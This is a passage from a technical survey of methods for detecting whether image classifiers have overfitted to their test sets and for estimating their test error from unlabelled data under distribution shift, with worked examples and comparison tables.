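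The p-values are also conservative because they come from an upper bound, capped at 1. A p-value of 1 means that the difference was too small to be evidence against independence at any significance level. It does not prove that the network is independent of the test set.

Researchers can also train the same design N times and average Tᵢ over the resulting networks before testing. This reduces the noise from random seeds, so the test can detect whether people adapted the architecture or training settings to the test set, though it can't detect whether someone published only the result from the best-scoring seed.

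### Artificial data and ImageNet

Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, for which they could compute the weights exactly. The inputs had 500 coordinates, and the class depended only on the sign of the first coordinate. They trained linear classifiers, then moved each correctly classified input a distance ε in the direction that raised the loss, unless this would change its true class. When the test examples were independent of the training examples, the average p-value was close to 1.

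They then trained classifiers on half of a 1,000-example test set, with a penalty that stopped them from using the first coordinate. The classifiers fitted those 500 examples perfectly, but their true error was about 50%. The test reliably rejected independence for ε between about 10 and 50, or 2% to 10% of an input's typical length. Smaller steps rarely changed a prediction, and much larger ones produced inputs so improbable that their weights were nearly zero. At ε = 6, the p-value averaged 0.60 for single classifiers but was 0.12 when the test averaged over 100 of them.

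The ImageNet experiment used VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network. Its standard preprocessing cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the middle of a larger image, so moving the square shifts the photograph without losing any pixels. The square could move up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 120 possible shifts per image.

| Network | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1,271,167 training images | independence rejected with 99.9994% confidence |
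| VGG16 | 50,000 test images | p = 0.96 |
| ResNet50, average of 120 retrained networks | 50,000 test images | p = 1 |

The first row is a control, since VGG16 depends on the images it was trained on. Only one of the four ways of choosing a shift detected this dependence. It picked the shift that most favoured a wrong class over the true one.

The test did not detect VGG16's dependence on its training data when Werpachowski and colleagues used only about as many training images as there are test images. The threshold depends on δ and m only through ln(3/δ)/m, so with the same average and variance, rejecting independence at 95% confidence would take about 400,000 training images, eight times the size of the test set. Test images influence a network through people's use of test results, which is far less direct than training on the images, so the p-values of 0.96 and 1 are weak evidence that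 the test set is still reliable.

The results are compatible with those of Recht and colleagues, who also found no sign of harmful adaptation on ImageNet. Their comparison would miss a drop that affects all networks equally. The adversarial test could in principle detect such a drop, because it examines one network or design at a time and needs no new images, but it is too weak to rule one out.

### An abandoned result for CIFAR-10

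The first version of the paper also reported evidence of overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set. Averaging over 1,250 retrained VGG-like networks gave p = 0.028, and four versions of another design gave p-values between 0.014 and 0.033. On Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, the VGG-like networks had p = 0.70. The new images were a poor control, because same-sized random subsets of the old test set gave similar p-values.

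Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022) point out in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* that the final version drops the claim. The final version excludes datasets with centred images, such as CIFAR-10, because shifting a centred image makes it less likely. The weight 1/(1 + n) is then wrong, and the test may reject independence even for a fresh test set.

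### Detecting dependence without measuring the gap

The method needs the true labels of the test images to count mistakes and to decide which images to leave in place. The test set's existing labels are enough, but the method can't be used when only unlabelled images are available.

It also doesn't measure how far the test error is from the true error. In the artificial example with overfitting, the weighted estimate was higher than the test error but still lower than the true error. So although a rejection shows that the classifier depends on the test set, the weighted estimate can't be used as a corrected error rate.

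Arora and Zhang use the length of a description to limit the difference between a network's error rate on the test set and its true error rate. They imagine a referee who knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing since, and count the bits needed to tell this referee how to train the network. The description can leave out the millions of trained weights, because the referee can train the network on the training set. By their estimate, 426 bits are enough for ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, if the referee already knows the earlier network AlexNet. ResNet-152's top five guesses missed the true class on 4.49% of the ImageNet test images, and the bound limits the true rate to 7.39%. If the referee doesn't know AlexNet, the limit is 8.49%. These numbers depend on how one counts the bits in an English description.

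Pavlitskaya and colleagues adapted the adversarial method to measure overfitting to the *training* set. They altered images with a single gradient step and measured the drop in accuracy for 16 CIFAR-10 networks with gaps of 7 to 54 points between training and validation accuracy. They report that metrics based on this and other alterations can tell overfitted networks from sound ones. But they left out the weights, because nobody could compute them for such perturbations. Without the weights, the drop in accuracy measures adversarial sensitivity, which can be high even in a network with a small generalization gap.

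Larger shifts or other transformations, such as small rotations, might make the original test more powerful. They would have to preserve the true class and the probability density, and using them would require counting all the images that are transformed into the same image.

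## Estimating test error from unlabelled data

The independence test of Werpachowski and colleagues requires labelled test images, but most inputs that a classifier receives in use have no labels. Researchers have developed many ways to estimate the error rate on such inputs. Several of them measure sensitivity by changing the input or retraining the network and counting how often the prediction changes.

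### Stable but wrong answers

If an alteration preserves the true class but changes the prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. So if a slight rotation changes 10% of a network's predictions but none of the true classes, the network's error rates on the original and rotated images must add up to at least 10%. Stable predictions don't guarantee a low error rate, because a network can give the same wrong answer every time.

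Take two classifiers that sort photographs into cats and dogs. They give the same class probabilities for daytime photographs and opposite ones for night photographs, so where one gives "cat" 90%, the other gives "dog" 90%. Day and night photographs lie far apart in input space, and the switch happens where there are no data. Both classifiers then have the same confidence on every photograph, the same distance to the nearest boundary, and the same Jacobian norm, which needs no labels. But if the first is wrong on 5% of photographs of either kind, and a tenth of all photographs show night scenes, the second has an error rate of

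0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%.

Labelled night photographs in the training set would normally reveal the problem. But if the training set contains only daytime photographs, both classifiers can fit it equally well. This is a case of *distribution shift*, in which the new inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

### Consistency and neighbouring inputs

The simplest estimators compare the predictions for an image and a transformed copy, for example a rotated one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, tested two such scores:

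- *Effective invariance* is the product of the network's confidence in its two predictions if they agree, and zero otherwise. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the same class give 0.72.
- *Consistency invariance* is the probability that the network gives, on the transformed copy, to the class it predicted for the original.

A higher average score over a test set should mean higher accuracy. However, a network can be very confident about a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues replace each image's score with an average over neighbouring test images. An image's neighbours are those that the network assigns to the same class after rotation. Each neighbour's weight is the dot product of its class probabilities and the image's, both taken after rotation.

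In one example, a network misclassified an image with a confidence of 0.991, while another classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.245. Pooling changed these scores to 0.431 and 0.839, so the correct network had the higher score.

They ranked 140 ImageNet networks by each score and compared each ranking with the ranking by accuracy. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of objects, pooling raised the rank correlation for effective invariance from 0.81 to 0.93. On ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' new test set, pooling made no significant difference. On photographs of wild animals from the iWildCam dataset, the correlation for effective invariance was only 0.36 before pooling and 0.39 after, and pooling reduced the correlation for consistency invariance from 0.26 to 0.18.

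Pooling can correct an isolated mistake, but not when a network confidently misclassifies a whole group of similar images, because the predictions for the neighbours are wrong too. Pooling also made no noticeable difference when Liu and colleagues followed one network across several test sets instead of comparing networks.

The study reports only correlations, and turning these scores into error rates would require networks or test sets with known accuracy.

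### Adversarial perturbations of an adapted network

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, estimate the error rate directly. Their method has three steps:

1. They copy the network and adapt the copy to the unlabelled images. The last layer stays fixed while the others learn to make confident predictions that are spread evenly over the classes and stay the same when the images are altered.
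2. For each image x, they search for the perturbation r, within a limit on its L2 size, that most changes the adapted network's class probabilities. This search needs no label, because it compares the network's output only with its own output on the unaltered image.
3. The estimated error is the share of images for which the original network's prediction on x differs from the adapted network's prediction on x + r.

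Without the perturbation, the estimate would miss every image on which both networks make the same mistake. The perturbation mainly changes predictions near a decision boundary, where mistakes are more likely. Random alterations often improved the estimate too, but sometimes left it too low.

The result depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Standard networks have adversarial examples close to almost every image, so a large enough perturbation would push the estimated error towards 100% even for an accurate network. Lee and colleagues therefore set the limit separately for each image. It increases with the adapted network's uncertainty, the difference between the two networks' outputs, the logarithm of the number of classes, and how widely the colours vary compared with the training images. They included the number of classes because it improved the estimates in their experiments,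 so they relied partly on labelled benchmarks to design the rule, although applying it requires no labels.

Across 63 combinations of training and test data, the estimates were off by 3.33 percentage points on average, compared with 5.15 points when the perturbation limit was the same for every image. The best competing method had the same average error of 3.33 points but needs the labelled training data, whereas Lee and colleagues' method needs only the network, the unlabelled images and the colour statistics of the training set.

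Applying the perturbations to the original network instead of an adapted copy made the estimates clearly worse. Much of the information comes from how the network's outputs change when it adapts to the new images, so these results do not show that adversarial sensitivity alone measures test error.

### Disagreement between training runs

Another approach is to repeat the training instead of altering the images. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same design and settings, and measured how often their predictions differed on unlabelled test images. If both networks have an error rate of 10%, they could disagree on 0% to 20% of the images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

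| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found the match for networks trained on separate datasets. The match is more surprising when both networks are trained on the same images, because one would expect them to make mostly the same mistakes. It is also more useful, because no labelled data have to be set aside for the second network.

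On many images the networks disagree more often than they err, while on many others they err more often than they disagree, and these differences roughly cancel out across images. If every image were either easy, so that all networks got it right, or so hard that they guessed at random, disagreement would equal error on each image. The images therefore do not all fall into these two groups.

Jiang and colleagues explain this balance by *calibration*. Imagine training the network many times, and let q be the share of runs that assign an image to class k. The runs are calibrated if, among all images with the same q, a fraction q really belongs to class k:

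P(true class is k | share of runs predicting k is q) = q, for every k and q.

With two classes, the proof takes three steps:

1. Consider all images that a share q of the runs assigns to class A. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a fraction q of these images belongs to class A, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to class B, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability q. The expected error is therefore also 2q(1 − q).
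3. Since the two rates are equal for every value of q, they are equal over the whole test set.

If q is 0.9, disagreement and error are both 18%. If the runs are overconfident and only 70% of these images belong to class A, disagreement is still 18%, but the error rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%.

The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, in which calibration holds on average over the classes. If this condition fails, the difference between expected disagreement and expected error is at most a corresponding calibration error. This bound is loose. For the networks that differed only in their initial weights, it was about 9.8 points, while the actual difference was 3.0.

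The theorem concerns averages over many runs, but a single pair of networks usually gave a good estimate. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) notes that the disagreement rate varied very little between pairs. Why it varies so little is an open question.

### Where disagreement fails

Checking calibration requires labels, so Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular. Calibration has to hold on the unlabelled data, and anyone with enough labels to check it could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data come from the training distribution.

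Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they included more of the images on which the networks disagreed, calibration got worse, even on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and it was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from ImageNet. Yet the difference between error and disagreement levelled off, so disagreement estimated test error better than the calibration measures would suggest. Kirsch and Gal accept the empirical pattern but conclude that these measures do not explain it.

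In an extreme case, an algorithm always produces a classifier that answers "frog", so its runs never disagree, however often they are wrong. Such a classifier does not fit its training data, whereas *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) notes that the original evidence came from networks with no training errors.

Networks that fit their training data can make the same mistakes. *Task Discovery* (2022) describes ways to divide a dataset into training and test images that are designed to mislead a network. Because the training images led them all to the same wrong rule, networks trained on these divisions usually agreed on most test images, even when their accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing between the two classes.

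Ordinary distribution shift can also break the match between disagreement and test error. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, disagreement was off by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and corrupted versions of it, but by 37.5 points on Office-Home, where networks trained on one style of image, such as clip art, classify another, such as photographs. Jiang and colleagues had mixed results with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the match held approximately except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, or trained on either photographs or sketches and tested on the other.

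A single pair may also be less reliable under shift. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 1,000 ImageNet training runs. On the standard validation images and ImageNet-V2, the runs' accuracies differed little more than expected by chance, but on more strongly shifted images some runs were truly better than others.

### Confidence and the spread of predictions

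Confidence-based methods need only one network and no perturbations. The simplest estimates accuracy as the network's average confidence, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimated error rate of 10%. This works if the network's confidence is calibrated on the new inputs, but networks are often too confident under distribution shift.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use labelled validation data from the training distribution to correct for this. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images with confidence below it equals the validation error. The estimated error on new images is the share with confidence below the same threshold. Suppose a network gets 8% of the validation images wrong. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 8% of all the validation images, the threshold is 0.62. If its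 confidence is below 0.62 on 15% of the new images, the estimated error is 15%.

The table shows the average estimation error in percentage points. The threshold here applies to the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. All the confidence figures are for networks that the researchers first calibrated on the validation data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
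|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet to other natural image sets | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| MNIST to other digit collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, with new subgroups in each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method did best in every row, but it was still off by more than 11 points when the classes contained subgroups missing from the training data. Garg and colleagues proved that it estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model where the frequency of a misleading feature changes. If the range of the informative feature also shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy.

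A network may also be confident because it assigns nearly everything to one class. *Dispersity* measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures of confidence, dispersity or both. The best overall was the *nuclear norm* of the matrix P that lists the class probabilities, with a row for each of n images and a column for each of k classes. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. When there are more images than classes, the scaled version is

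(sum of the singular values of P) / √(kn).

With ten classes, the value is 1 if the network is completely confident and assigns a tenth of the images to each class. It is about 0.32 if the network confidently assigns every image to the same class, and 0.1 if it gives every class a probability of 10% on every image. The norm is therefore high only when predictions are both confident and varied. It would still be 1 if the network confidently mistook every cat for a dog, every dog for a frog, and so on through all ten classes.

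Deng and colleagues tested each measure in two ways. They evaluated single networks on many test sets and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. They also ranked many networks on the same test set.

| Measure | One network, many test sets (R²) | Many networks, one test set (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.656 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.891 | 0.760 |
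| Evenness of the predicted classes | 0.914 | 0.529 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.883 |

The averages don't show how much the results differ between small and large shifts. When ranking networks on ImageNet-V2, whose images resemble the training images, the threshold method had a correlation of 0.99 and the nuclear norm 0.94. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which networks look for tumours, the threshold method's correlation fell to 0.11 and the nuclear norm's to 0.77. A threshold chosen on validation images may no longer be suitable after a large shift.

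Measures of dispersity work best when the true classes are about equally common. On iWildCam, where they are not, more evenly spread predictions were associated with lower accuracy. On ImageNet with artificially unbalanced classes, the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, but average confidence remained informative.

Deng and colleagues fitted a line to predict accuracy from the nuclear norm, using test sets they made by corrupting labelled images. Natural test sets fell close to this line in their plots, but the line may not fit other kinds of shift.

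*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also reports that estimates from average confidence became less accurate under shift, with errors increasing as the distribution of predicted classes moved further from that of the training labels. A method that compares predictions with the training labels' distribution was less affected, and most of its errors stayed below 10 points.

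### Why shift requires assumptions

Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator can work for every kind of shift. Suppose we know the exact training distribution, including its labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. We can still determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if our assumptions leave one possibility for how likely each class is given each input. If two possibilities remain, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and we cannot tell from unlabelled data which is right.

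A medical example shows how this happens. In the training data, half of the patients have a disease. A symptom occurs in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so 60% of all patients have it. The classifier predicts the disease whenever the symptom is present, and its error rate is 20%. At a new clinic, only 36% of the patients have the symptom. There are at least two explanations:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs has changed, but a given input still implies the same probability of disease. In the training data, 25% of patients with the symptom were healthy and 12.5% of those without it were sick. The new error rate is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.
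- **Label shift:** the disease is less common, but it produces the symptom as often as before. For 36% of patients to have the symptom, 10% must be sick. The new error rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.

The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, but the error falls in one and rises in the other, so an estimator that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that identifying the type of shift from unlabelled data is generally difficult or impossible. Most estimators assume covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

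The methods in this section make more specific assumptions, often without stating them:

| Method | Labelled data needed to estimate an error rate | What has to hold on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, with or without pooling | Networks or test sets with known accuracy | Transformations preserve the class, and inconsistent predictions are wrong more often |
| Perturbing an adapted network | None | The rule for the perturbation size still works, and the classes are roughly balanced |
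| Disagreement | The original training set, to train a second network | Repeated training runs are calibrated |
| Average confidence | None | The network is calibrated |
| Confidence threshold | Validation data from the training distribution | The share of images below the threshold still equals the error rate |
| Nuclear norm | Test sets with known accuracy | The fitted line still applies, and the classes are not too unbalanced |

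When the new inputs come from the training distribution, labelled validation data give a reliable estimate of test error, and a confidence threshold adds little. Disagreement between separately trained networks is more useful in this case, because all the labelled data can go into training. Its accuracy as an estimate has been observed in experiments but is not guaranteed. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the studies of disagreement and test error do not establish when separately trained networks will agree.

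A small number of labels can make unlabelled data much more useful. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines several classifiers' scores on 1,000 unlabelled examples with 20 to 100 labelled ones. The method models how the scores are distributed within each class, uses this to estimate how likely each class is for every unlabelled example, and calculates the classifiers' error rates. On tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments, this made estimates of accuracy and other performance measures 5.1 times as precise as using the labelled examples alone. With 100 labels and a true error of 10%, the labels alone would give a standard error of 3 percentage points.

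Shanmugam and colleagues' method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so when the distribution shifts, the labels have to come from the new data. A few labelled night photographs would usually show which of the two cat and dog classifiers is wrong on 95% of night photographs, while more labelled daytime photographs would not help.
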